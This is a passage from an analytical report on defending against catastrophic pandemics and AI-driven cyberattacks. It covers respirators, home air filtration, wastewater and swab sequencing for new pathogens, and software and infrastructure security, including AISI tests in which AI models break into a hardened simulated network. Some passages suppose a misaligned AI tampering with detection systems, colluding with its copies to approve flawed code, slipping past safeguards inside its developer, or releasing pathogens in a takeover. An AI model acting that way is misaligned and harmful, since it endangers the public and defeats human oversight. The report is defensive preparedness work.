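Distribution should be easier, at least while the post is working. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed sending N95s to every American home through the system that delivered free COVID-19 tests, and the same system could deliver reusable respirators. Employers could also keep respirators at work. But ordinary rules require medical checks and other steps before an employer hands out a respirator, so regulators would need to decide in advance when to relax those rules. Standards for respirators for the general public are also unfinished. In the summer of 2026, a National Academies committee was due to hear an update on a specification still in progress.

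### Fit and the hours without a mask

Snyder-Beattie says his preferred model fits 90% of faces on the first try. If so, 5 million of the 50 million essential workers would need another size or a different device. Beards break the seal, and some people cannot wear these masks because of religious customs or assistive devices. A hood with a powered fan would suit many of these people, but it costs $600–2,500 and can be loud.

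Comfort matters because a mask protects only while someone is wearing it. If a worker receives 10% of their exposure while eating, drinking or resting without a respirator, one that blocks 99% of particles the rest of the time reduces their total exposure only about ninefold, instead of a hundredfold. A fiftyfold reduction would require cutting the unprotected share to about 1%. Clean break rooms and a safe place to eat could therefore reduce this worker's exposure more than a better respirator would.

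People will probably be more careful when infection means likely death, as *The four pillars* assumes. Experience with elastomeric respirators is mixed. In spring 2020 Allegheny Health Network, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, gave them to about 1,800 staff and almost stopped using disposable N95s within a month. The Federation of American Scientists also reports that workers prefer elastomeric respirators in dangerous places. But Snyder-Beattie says that health workers dislike how the masks look and how hard it is to talk through them, and that moisture collects inside. He had not yet worn one for a full working week, though his team planned to try.

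### Protecting homes with what is already there

People also need places where they can take their masks off. If a disease spreads only from person to person, they can mostly stay at home with their own household, and a box-fan filter would help where someone might be infected. The plan's more ambitious ideas are for a pathogen that persists in soil and dust, as mirror bacteria might, and so makes outdoor air dangerous.

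The basic method is to push air into the house through a very good filter. This raises the pressure slightly, so air flows out through any cracks. Snyder-Beattie estimates that about 60% of American houses have a furnace fan strong enough to do this with a HEPA filter. There wouldn't be enough HEPA filters, so people might have to make filters from the fibreglass insulation in their walls.

*The four pillars* aims for a 1,000- to 100,000-fold reduction in a building that randomly chosen people could convert within two weeks. That is much harder than cleaning the air in a classroom. If 1% of the incoming air bypasses the filter, the indoor air can't be more than about 100 times cleaner than the air outside unless something else cleans it. A home-made filter that fits loosely in its frame could easily leak that much.

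Glycol vapour might provide the extra cleaning. Triethylene glycol, a chemical used to process natural gas, kills airborne microbes at concentrations too low to see. In 1940s tests, glycol vapours cut airborne microbes by a factor of up to about 10,000, but Snyder-Beattie expects a factor of around 30 in ordinary buildings because fresh air keeps carrying the vapour away. The United States already makes enough triethylene glycol to treat all its industrial floorspace continuously. Snyder-Beattie believes it is very safe, though he wants more studies of long-term exposure.

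Almost all of this is untested, so a family following these instructions today would be relying on calculations alone. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the idea had taken up a small part of one researcher's time and that nobody was working on it full time. *The four pillars* estimates that testing the methods and writing a guidebook would cost perhaps $5–10 million a year, which makes this one of the cheapest parts of the plan to start.

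### Keeping food and electricity coming

Filtering a house's air requires electricity. If 50 million homes each ran a 500-watt furnace fan continuously, they would use about 25 gigawatts, roughly 5% of average American electricity consumption. The grid could probably supply that if enough people came to work. But American planners expect up to 40% of workers to be absent in an extreme pandemic, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Respirators would reduce illness among those who did come in, and Snyder-Beattie suggests that power-plant staff could live on site to avoid infecting their families.

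Food is a harder problem because families can stay indoors only if farmers, drivers and warehouse workers keep supplying them. Those workers need fuel, spare parts and working payment systems. Some COVID-19 vaccines had more than 200 components from many countries, so protecting only American workers might not keep American vaccine factories running. Mirror bacteria could also kill crops, and respirators would not prevent that.

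Snyder-Beattie acknowledges that a hostile AI might combine a biological attack with cyberattacks or drones, which would make defence much more complicated. A terrorist group that released only a virus would be easier to withstand, because power and delivery systems would initially be undamaged. Against either attacker, it is better to store respirators in homes and workplaces than in a central warehouse, because distributing them from a warehouse depends on computers and lorries. People also have to know when to put them on, and a pathogen that caused no symptoms for months could infect most people before they knew they needed to.

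## How quickly could a system be built that detects any new pathogen?

People can put on respirators, stay at home or switch on far-UVC lamps only after someone has noticed that a dangerous pathogen is spreading. Laboratories can already find unexpected viruses in a city's sewage without waiting for anyone to fall ill. But they do this in few places, the results usually take two weeks, and officials have no agreed way of responding to them.

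### Why existing tests could miss a new pathogen

Health authorities usually discover an outbreak because doctors see a cluster of similar illnesses or because a laboratory tests for the right pathogen. Doctors won't see a cluster if infected people feel well. HIV spread for decades before American doctors described the first cases of AIDS in 1981, because people typically stay healthy for years after infection.

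Most wastewater monitoring relies on PCR, which can't find unknown sequences. The CDC's national network routinely tracks COVID-19, seasonal and avian flu, RSV, measles and mpox, according to *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (The Sick Times, 2026). Monitoring can miss even known diseases if they aren't on the list. In *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering*, a review of the testing company Biobot's work at the football World Cup, Matus and Harrison (2026) write that routine testing largely missed one of the largest foodborne outbreaks in American history as it spread that summer.

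Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so a laboratory can find a pathogen without knowing in advance what to look for.

### From a sample to an alarm

Wastewater is the cheapest way to sample many people. One treatment plant may serve a million people, including those who feel well or never see a doctor. But wastewater dilutes pathogens. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman et al.) found that viruses that infect humans typically made up only 3 to 18 of every million sequences in the datasets analysed.

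Sewage from aircraft toilets contains a much larger share of human viruses, according to preliminary results from SecureBio (2026), a Massachusetts non-profit that does much of the work in this field. Nasal swabs are better for detecting respiratory viruses, but staff have to persuade people to give them. Some pathogens might appear in neither sewage nor nasal swabs, so SecureBio has also studied the blood supply.

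A machine then reads short fragments of the DNA or RNA in the sample. *NAO Updates, July 2025*, by SecureBio's detection team (then called the Nucleic Acid Observatory), puts the cost at about $3 per billion genetic letters on Illumina machines and $300 on Oxford Nanopore machines. Nanopore still suits swabs, because swabs need less sequencing and the machines can return data within a day.

Software compares the fragments with known genomes. A fragment that resembles a known virus but differs in many places may come from a new relative of it. A fragment that joins part of a virus to a sequence that doesn't belong there may be engineered. A pathogen unlike any known one is much harder to recognise, because sewage is full of harmless microbes that nobody has catalogued, but analysts can look for sequences that are unusual for that site. SecureBio now gives the flagged fragments to frontier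 AI models, which has cut its human reviewers' work by about 80%.

Before raising an alarm, the laboratory has to rule out contamination and recover more of the genome. In its call for research proposals, *Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Detection*, Blueprint Biosecurity asks for methods that could do this in under 24 hours. Once scientists know the sequence, they can design a PCR test that other laboratories can use to find out how far the pathogen has spread.

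### How many people must be infected first?

The answer depends on how much of the virus reaches the sample. Grimm and colleagues measure this with RA(1%), the fraction of all sequencing reads that come from a virus in a week when 1% of the population catches it. If half as many people catch it, the fraction halves.

They assume that analysts raise the alarm after seeing 100 reads from the virus in total. New infections add up from week to week, and so do the reads, which gives a simple formula:

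weekly reads needed = 100 ÷ (RA(1%) × percentage of people infected so far)

Suppose a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 starts spreading in a city of a million people, and the city wants to detect it by the time 1,000 people (0.1%) have caught it. In samples from Southern California, RA(1%) for the COVID-19 virus was about 0.000000059. The laboratory therefore needs 100 ÷ (0.000000059 × 0.1), or about 17 billion reads a week. At 300 letters per read and $3 per billion letters, the sequencing costs about $15,000 a week, excluding staff, transport and preparation.

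The table repeats the calculation with values from two other American datasets. Its last column shows how many people would be infected before an alarm if the laboratory made only 1 billion reads a week.

| Where the samples came from | Weekly reads for an alarm at 1,000 infections | Weekly sequencing cost | Infections before an alarm at 1 billion reads a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California | 4.3 billion | $3,900 | 4,300 |
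| Southern California | 17 billion | $15,000 | 17,000 |
| Ohio | 2.6 trillion | $2.3 million | No alarm |

Grimm and colleagues found the same virus about 600 times harder to detect in the Ohio samples than in the Northern Californian ones, even after they adjusted for local infection rates. They suspect the cause was differences in the sewers and in how the laboratories handled the samples. So nobody can promise a city a particular level of protection without first testing the system there.

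The type of virus also matters. Detecting norovirus, which people shed in faeces, took far fewer reads than detecting the COVID-19 virus in all three datasets. Influenza A did not appear in the ordinary sequencing data, so a new virus shed the way flu is might infect a large share of a city before it was detected in wastewater. Nasal swabs would be more likely to detect it.

Laboratories can reduce the cost by using probes that pull chosen viruses out of the sample before sequencing. With Southern California's samples, this cut the yearly cost of detecting a COVID-like virus at 0.01% of the population from $7.87 million to $287,000. But probes share PCR's weakness, because someone has to choose which viruses to look for. Probes can also pick up close relatives of the chosen viruses, but a laboratory that relied on them alone could miss an unfamiliar pathogen.

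### How delay multiplies infections

An outbreak keeps growing while a sample is transported and analyzed. For the hypothetical virus from earlier sections, with an R0 of 3 and five days between rounds of infection, the number of infections doubles about every 3.2 days. If 1,000 people are infected on the day someone collects the sample, the number is about 1,900 after three days, 4,700 after seven and 22,000 after fourteen.

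Cutting the turnaround from fourteen days to three reduces the number of infections at the time of the alarm about elevenfold. Getting the same reduction from more sequencing would take eleven times as many reads. In practice the delays are somewhat longer, because people don't shed virus as soon as they're infected, and a wastewater plant that samples once a week can miss the day the virus first becomes detectable.

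Detection also affects whether a vaccine could arrive in time. The earlier comparison with the 100-day goal counted from the first case, but nobody can start designing a vaccine until they know about the virus. Suppose the outbreak begins in a monitored city, analysts find it at 1,000 infections, and the result takes three days. The alarm then comes about 33 days after the first case, which leaves 30 days before the virus reaches a million new cases per round. If cleaner air cut transmission by 52.5%, the alarm would come after about 83 days but leave 112 days, so a 100-day vaccine would be ready about 12 days before the virus reached that level.

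### What operates in 2026

The largest public effort to sequence everything in American wastewater is CASPER, a coalition of laboratories that includes SecureBio. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites in nine states, with about a billion read pairs per sample. The data follow known trends in COVID-19, influenza A and RSV. By March 2026 CASPER had also detected measles 21 times, once from what appeared to be a single case among more than a million people. That is far better than the table suggests, partly because a few reads are enough to identify a virus that analysts already know. SecureBio doesn't know how many measles cases CASPER missed.

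In November 2025 CASPER found mumps downstream of an international airport. The sequence exactly matched a vaccine strain not used in the United States, so the virus probably came from a recently vaccinated traveller. A test that could identify mumps but not the strain could have led to an unnecessary investigation.

SecureBio also runs Zephyr, which collects nasal swabs from volunteers in Boston. It has found four coronaviruses other than the one that causes COVID-19 and more than a dozen types of rhinovirus, a cause of colds. Zephyr is still small. It collected about 12,000 swabs in the 2025–26 respiratory season, perhaps 500 a week. At that rate, about 0.6% of the population it samples must be infected for it to have a 95% chance of swabbing at least one infected person in a given week.

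The CDC has far more samples but fully sequences few of them. Its Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance programme takes swabs from arriving air passengers and collects aircraft wastewater. In the winter of 2021–22, it found the Omicron subvariant BA.3 about six weeks before anyone else reported it in the United States. The CDC's wastewater network has helped several states curb measles outbreaks, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*. But according to an essay from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), CDC funding was restricted to targeted tests, leaving metagenomic sequencing largely unfunded.

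CDC's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriation Committees* requests an extra $45 million from Congress in the 2027 financial year for the planned Biothreat Radar. The money would pay for sequencing samples from travellers and building capacity in domestic laboratories. Most of the system does not exist yet.

In Britain, mSCAPE gathers metagenomic data that hospitals produce while diagnosing patients. It does not appear to have published its sample numbers or findings. Because it depends on people going to hospital, it would help little against a pathogen that causes no symptoms. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) also has a wastewater programme, PRISM, which is receiving £3 million for its next phase, according to UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026). The agency has monitored sewage for polio for four years and has spent the past year testing ways to detect other threats.

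| Programme | What it samples | Scale | Speed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASPER | City wastewater | 27 sites, 13 million people | Usually 14 days, at best 7 | Covers about 4% of Americans |
| Zephyr | Nasal swabs | Over 16,000 swabs by March 2026 | Not stated | One city |
| CDC wastewater network | City wastewater | About 1,300 sites | Varies by site | Mostly tests for known pathogens |
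| Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance | Air passengers and aircraft wastewater | Over 1 million participants by January 2026 | Varies by test | Mostly tests for known pathogens |
| Biothreat Radar | Travellers and domestic samples | $45 million requested | 24 hours planned | Largely unbuilt |
| mSCAPE | Hospital patients | No published figures found | No published figures found | Misses people who feel well |

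Coverage elsewhere is thinner. Barron's *Scaling wastewater surveillance for global biosecurity* notes that dozens of countries monitor wastewater, but mostly for particular targets. The University of Bath's *Global initiative will harness wastewater as an early warning system* (2026) announces a coordinated day of sampling around the world on 31 March 2027. A single day can show which laboratories can take part, but an early warning system has to run every week. Many people in poorer countries also have no sewer connection, so sampling at treatment plants would miss them however many laboratories joined.

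### Could a pathogen still infect almost everyone unnoticed?

Buterin argues that with enough real-time sequencing, a quiet biological weapon could hardly spread worldwide without being detected. He thinks this would hold even if an attacker released several pathogens at once, or chemicals that became dangerous only in combination. Sequencing could detect the viruses but not the chemicals.

He is probably right on the narrow point, at least about viruses that reach the samples in reasonable amounts. A pathogen that infects nearly everyone must also spread through the monitored cities. At CASPER's current sequencing depth, a virus that shed like the COVID-19 virus would trigger an alarm in either Californian city before 2% of residents had caught it.

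The time left after that is a bigger problem. With Southern California's figures, 1.7% of the city would have been infected when the decisive sample was taken. If the virus doubled every 3.2 days, about a third of the city would have been infected by the time a result came back fourteen days later, compared with about 3% if the result took three days. If the virus instead doubled every two weeks, only 3.4% would have been infected even after fourteen days.

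Sequencing is therefore most valuable against a pathogen that spreads slowly and causes few symptoms, which is also the kind doctors are most likely to miss. Similarly, in a model from RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, environmental sampling detected new pathogens fastest, but it lost this advantage when the disease spread very easily or made people visibly ill.

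Releasing a dozen pathogens, as the AI in *AI 2027* does, makes it harder to keep all of them hidden. If the system had an independent 50% chance of missing each one, the chance of missing all twelve would be about 1 in 4,000. But the chances would not be independent if an attacker designed all the pathogens to exploit the same weakness in the system. Finding one pathogen also would not reveal the others, and releasing them in many cities at once would leave less time to respond.

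An attacker who understood the system might also choose a pathogen that it detects poorly. SecureBio plans to hire outside specialists to look for such gaps, and using several kinds of sample makes the gaps harder to exploit. Terrorists would have little opportunity to test whether the real system detects their pathogen. A misaligned AI might be able to study the system's software or tamper with its results, and that danger grows as laboratories let AI models dismiss flagged sequences without a human check.

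Detecting the pathogen would not save people already infected. If the AI in *AI 2027* learned that its plan had been discovered, it could release its chemical spray early and kill them.

### The gap between alarm and action

Health officials who detected one of the pathogens in *AI 2027* would also have to decide whether to disrupt millions of lives because of an unfamiliar genetic sequence, while they still had no patients.

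They are poorly prepared for much simpler cases. The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) describes a 2025 incident in which a contractor sequencing American wastewater found fragments of the COVID-19 virus's spike protein together with apparently synthetic material. The contractor could not rule out something malicious and sent health leaders a jargon-filled report just before a holiday weekend. Experts needed several days to trace the material to a laboratory contaminant.

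Real signals can be misleading too. In 2024, several wastewater sites detected H5 avian flu, which led to costly investigations. The virus had come from milk processing and from washing farm vehicles, not from infected people. State and local officials lost trust in BioWatch, an older American system meant to detect biological attacks, because of its false positives.

False alarms become more common as a network grows. If 1 in 1,000 samples produced a false alarm, a laboratory handling 80 samples a week would have about four a year. A network of 1,300 sites sampling weekly would have about 68 a year. Since real attacks are very rare, nearly every alarm would be false, and officials would soon learn to wait before acting. Waiting a week would let the fast virus infect nearly five times as many people.

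Having a second laboratory test a fresh sample would remove most of these errors. The second test would have to be quick, and contamination in shared chemicals could still give both laboratories a false result. Officials also need to agree beforehand on who decides and what each level of evidence justifies. The Center for Health Security says that a detection of Nipah virus in Nashville's sewage would probably be a laboratory error and call for a retest, whereas engineered sequences in an H5N1 genome would need urgent expert attention. It finds that no standard system exists for making such distinctions in real time.

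PulseNet, the American network that traces food poisoning, shows that officials can learn to use sequencing well. It introduced the technology in phases, along with shared standards and trained staff in the states, and now prevents an estimated 270,000 illnesses a year. But PulseNet deals with familiar bacteria and regular outbreaks, so its staff get constant practice that people watching for a once-in-a-generation attack would lack.

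### What could grow within a year

Speed is the easiest thing to improve. SecureBio says in *Building a three day early warning* that it will use a $17.2 million grant to cut its turnaround from fourteen days to three within a year, mainly through better transport, automation and data processing. It also plans to raise its volume to 80 billion read pairs a week and expand swabbing to three more cities. Its laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week but runs well below that because the materials are expensive. At the 2025 price, sequencing 80 billion read pairs would cost about $72,000 a week.

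That volume would be enough for 80 wastewater sites at CASPER's present depth. If these sites were as large on average as the existing 27, they would cover about 39 million people, or 11% of Americans. The equipment could handle this within a year, but SecureBio would first need agreements with dozens more utilities and health departments. SecureBio says robustly protecting a country would take significantly more money and effort.

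Analyzing weekly samples from all 1,300 CDC sites at the same depth would cost about $60 million a year for sequencing alone and require roughly sixteen laboratories of SecureBio's size. A government could get earlier warning for less by focusing on places where new infections arrive first. In an essay, IFP proposes swabbing travellers at 20 American airports for $44 million and sequencing aircraft wastewater at six for $10 million. According to its simulations, swabbing would detect a new respiratory pathogen before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it.

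IFP expects the whole federal system to take two to three years and cost up to $100 million a year. Since the CDC already collects samples from travellers, it could start sequencing more of them sooner if Congress paid for it. It would take longer to add airports, laboratories and trained analysts, and to write rules for sharing the data without exposing people's own DNA.

In the one-year window, the United States could have three-day detection in a limited number of cities and airports. National coverage is possible in the three-year window only if the government pays for it almost immediately. Regular sequencing across most of the world would probably need the ten-year window, because many countries would have to build laboratories and agree to report what they found. Within months, officials could write a plan for responding to alarms and rehearse it using the samples and laboratories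 they already have.

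## How quickly can critical software and hardware be made secure?

Sequencing laboratories, respirator deliveries and the electricity for air filters all depend on computers. To secure those computers, researchers find flaws, programmers write patches to fix them, and whoever runs the affected machines installs the patches. Developers can also rebuild a system so that a whole class of flaw cannot occur, instead of finding and patching those flaws one at a time. AI has made finding flaws, writing patches and some kinds of rebuilding much faster, but it has sped up installation less, which depends on the machines' owners.

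### Buterin's case for defenders

Many security specialists think attackers will always find a way in, so defenders can only patch quickly and deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. Buterin argues that defenders will eventually have a large advantage, partly because developers will be able to check their code with AI before releasing it. He also cites falling bug rates and the spread of sandboxing.

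His evidence for falling bug rates is weak. It is a trend line from a survey he had compiled by GPT Deep Research, an AI tool. It shows bugs per thousand lines of code over time, assuming top-quality security techniques, which most software doesn't get. The total number of bugs can also rise while the rate falls. If the rate halves while the amount of code triples, the total rises by half. His point about developers checking their code first is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the trend.

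The two exceptions that Buterin allows, unimportant software and badly specified goals, may endanger critical systems more than he thinks. Unimportant software is often connected to important software. In 2013, thieves reached the payment systems of the American retailer Target using a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor.

Specifying what people want is also difficult in critical systems. In December 2015, hackers used stolen passwords and the control software of three Ukrainian power companies to open circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. The commands looked valid, so even bug-free software would have executed them unless its designers had specified which commands to reject.

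Buterin may still be right about the long-term outcome for cybersecurity, but if there are one or three years to prepare, how long each job takes matters more.

### The race to install the PHP patches

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency patches for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take over a web server. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, writes that the flaws were more than a decade old. Researchers had noticed them in 2024, but they went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security firm Calif worked out how to exploit them, with help from AI.

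*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did. That is a fair description of the attack, but people had already seen the bugs and left them alone. The episode is a warning about other old software, whose developers also have long lists of bugs they haven't fixed.

Calif told the maintainers privately months before the public release, but once it came, owners had only hours to update their servers. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw attempted attacks even before the patches came out. Government agencies and media organisations took websites offline while they updated their servers. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, stresses that this was a precaution, so the outages don't show that the sites had been hacked. By the end of October, Whittaker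 judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

Hospitals and power companies often can't shut down for an afternoon to install a security update, as a news site can. Installation also has to be nearly complete. A company that patches 99% of its 10,000 servers still has 100 that an attacker can enter, and AI makes it easy to look for them.

Delays in installing patches have caused serious harm. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Fifty-nine days later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts, not all of which had installed the patch.

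In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers used only known weaknesses. Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, as Martin (2026) reported in September in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. More patches mean that more flaws can be fixed, but they also mean more work for the people who install them.

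The NCSC now wants organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Installing patches that quickly leaves little time for testing. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines in hospitals and airports. Organisations can reduce the danger of a faulty update by updating a few machines first and keeping a quick way to undo the change.

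### An AI attack on a hardened network

Quick patching would protect people from attackers who reuse known flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether AI can break into a simulated network that has no deliberately planted weakness. Earlier simulations included one, but AISI's hardest, Zero Energy, does not. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it, and experts reviewed its design.

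AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run. The times and costs in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
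| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Several conditions made the attack easier, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access.

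The test therefore shows that good design and automatic controls, without people responding, no longer stop the best AI once it has a foothold. It doesn't show that either model could break into a real company and stay hidden. The safeguards on the public version make it harder for a criminal to use the model this way, but they would help less in a takeover, because a misaligned AI running inside the company that developed it might not be subject to them.

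AI models' hacking ability has improved very quickly. In April, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task AI could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the tasks would become about six times as long in one year and 200 times as long in three, and newer models have already exceeded that trend.

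Well-built systems can still resist attack by AI models, at least for now, which is a reason to rebuild the most important systems. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate for GPT-6 Astra on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

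### What memory-safe languages prevent

Programmers wrote much of the world's essential software in C and C++. These languages let a program read or write the wrong part of memory, and attackers exploit such mistakes. In the Heartbleed flaw of 2014, a visitor could send a web server a short message, claim that it was much longer and ask for a copy. The server would send back the message along with whatever lay next to it in memory, which could include passwords.

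A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most of these errors. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. A running program stops if it tries to read past the end of a list. Rust does not prevent a programmer from checking the wrong password or giving every user an administrator's rights.

Microsoft reported in 2019 that memory errors caused about 70% of the security flaws it patched each year. Around the same time, Google began shifting new Android code to memory-safe languages, and memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. The decline is encouraging, and it happened with most of the old code still in place, but it took six years.

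AI can replace old code much faster. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using AI to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust from Zig, a language without Rust's protections. Sumner used about 64 copies of Claude at a time and translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. The AI would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed a year. One copy of Claude translated each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for mistakes. The new version passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes more than a million checks.

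In 2024 DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced TRACTOR, a programme to automate the translation of old C code into Rust.

Sumner's rewrite did not prove that Bun was secure. Tests cover only the situations somebody thought to check, and the translation passed them all but still introduced 19 known faults. About 4% of the Rust code is in "unsafe" blocks, where the compiler's guarantees don't fully apply, and Bun still relies on large C and C++ components. One of the mistakes Claude's reviewers caught would have freed the same memory twice, even though the code compiled without errors.

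Another fault shows the value and the limits of memory safety. An error carried over in the translation to Rust made Bun try to write one place past the end of a list. The old version for Mac and Linux would have corrupted the memory there, but the Rust version crashed. A crash gives an attacker less control, but it could still stop a pump or a ventilator.

### Proving that software is correct

Formal verification can rule out errors that tests would miss. Suppose a programmer writes a function that removes the minus sign from a number, so that −5 becomes 5. The specification says that the result must be at least zero and equal to either the input or its negative. The proof has two cases:

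1. If the input is zero or more, the function returns it unchanged, which meets the specification.
2. If the input is negative, the function returns its negative, which should be positive.

The second case fails for one input. A standard 32-bit whole number ranges from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the correct answer for the lowest number doesn't fit. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of trying that number. A proof checker rejects the proof until the programmer handles that input.

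The specification has to be right too. If it required only that the result be at least zero, a function that always returned zero would pass.

The best-known proof of a large program concerns seL4, which is small for an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at the Australian research centre NICTA proved that seL4's C code does what its specification requires. The proof rules out whole classes of error, including reading past the end of a list and using memory that the kernel has released. Researchers later proved that seL4, if set up correctly, stops programs from reading or altering each other's data without permission. For some processors they also checked the compiled program, so users need not trust the compiler.

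These guarantees depend on the processor working as its manual describes and on some start-up and low-level code being correct. The proofs don't cover attacks that infer secrets from how long an operation takes. Programs that run on seL4 can still contain flaws, but the kernel can confine the damage. In an American military research programme, security experts who already controlled a non-critical part of a robotic helicopter could not use it to reach the flight controls, which seL4 kept separate.

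The proof for the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years, including the time to build tools, or about half a working day per line. At that rate, a proof for a program as long as Bun's original code would take about 1,200 person-years. Because proofs take so much labor, most companies have relied on testing.

With AI, proving that software is correct takes far less work. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave AI models thousands of specifications, mostly for small tasks, and asked for programs with proofs that a computer could check. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust code, and 27% in Lean. In early 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described a larger project in which Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a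 compressed file always returns the original.

The programmer Kiran Gopinathan then tested the new library with automatically generated input. He found a crash in a part that nobody had verified and a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs. The proof was valid but didn't cover either piece of code. Models have improved greatly since then, so deciding what to prove may soon be harder than getting the proof.

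Proofs are also useful when the AI that writes them might be misaligned, because a small, separate program checks every step. People still have to read the specification carefully, but they don't have to trust the AI. Bun's reviewers, by contrast, were copies of the model that wrote the code, and a misaligned model might deliberately approve flawed code written by its copies.

When there is little time to prepare, it makes sense to prove the correctness of the small components that separate important systems from everything else. A verified kernel or network gateway of 10,000 lines could contain the damage from bugs in the millions of unverified lines behind it. Engineers would still need to fit it to existing machines.

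### Why power, water and hospital equipment changes slowly

Power stations, waterworks and factories use industrial controllers, small computers that open valves and start motors. These typically stay in service for 10–15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, according to guidance from the US standards agency NIST. The FBI estimates that medical devices can last 10–30 years. Hospitals may still be using them long after their makers stop issuing patches.

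If owners replace controllers only when they wear out after 15 years, 13% will have been replaced after two years, 20% after three and 67% after ten. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain could face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blames years of buying "tech on the cheap". *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos had already beaten AISI's simulation of an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts.

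Several things stop owners from moving faster. An operator may have to shut down a plant to update its controllers, and American nuclear reactors stop for refuelling only every 18–24 months. A safety controller may have to be tested and certified again after a change. Hospitals usually can't modify a scanner themselves and must wait for the manufacturer. American regulators have required makers of new connected devices to plan for security updates since 2023, but this requirement does little for scanners already in use.

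Security staff are especially scarce in the water industry. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. Most serve fewer than 3,300 people, and many have no security specialist. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency said that over 70% of the systems it had recently inspected were breaking basic security requirements, and that some had never changed their default passwords. In 2023 the agency had tried to make states check water systems' cybersecurity, but it withdrew the rule after several states and industry groups sued.

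AI could rewrite a controller's software in days, but someone would still have to test it on the physical machine, because a simulation might miss how a 20-year-old pump behaves when its valve sticks. Owners can often protect old equipment sooner by disconnecting it from the internet. They can also install a one-way link that lets measurements out but blocks incoming commands, though staff must then travel to the site to change settings. These measures could take weeks or months at each site, and they protect against both criminals and a misaligned AI.

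Keeping manual controls also helps. In Ukraine in 2015, engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. That works only if the equipment has manual controls and enough people know how to use them.

### The year-2000 deadline

Organisations have repaired old systems on a huge scale before. To save memory, early programmers often stored years as two digits, so many computers would have mistaken 2000 for 1900. American government and business spent roughly $100 billion on the problem. Only 35% of the federal government's most important systems were ready in February 1998, but 92% were ready by the end of March 1999.

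The Y2K repair effort is a useful precedent for a short window, but many repairs had started long before that window. The Social Security Administration began its repairs in 1989. GAO advised other agencies to expect at least a year of testing, which might take about half of their resources. Faster programming would therefore have shortened only part of the work.

Everyone knew the Y2K deadline, and any organisation that missed it would be embarrassed. The White House published progress reports, and a 1998 law protected companies from some lawsuits if they shared information about the problem. AI attacks have no comparable deadline, so managers can keep postponing upgrades.

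The year-2000 problem was also simpler than cybersecurity. Programmers knew what they were looking for, and no attackers were searching for the dates they missed. Few serious failures followed, even in countries such as Italy that had prepared much less, so historians still disagree about how much of the spending was necessary. Repairs could also cause failures. A faulty patch disrupted data from American spy satellites for days.

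### Can anyone trust the chips?

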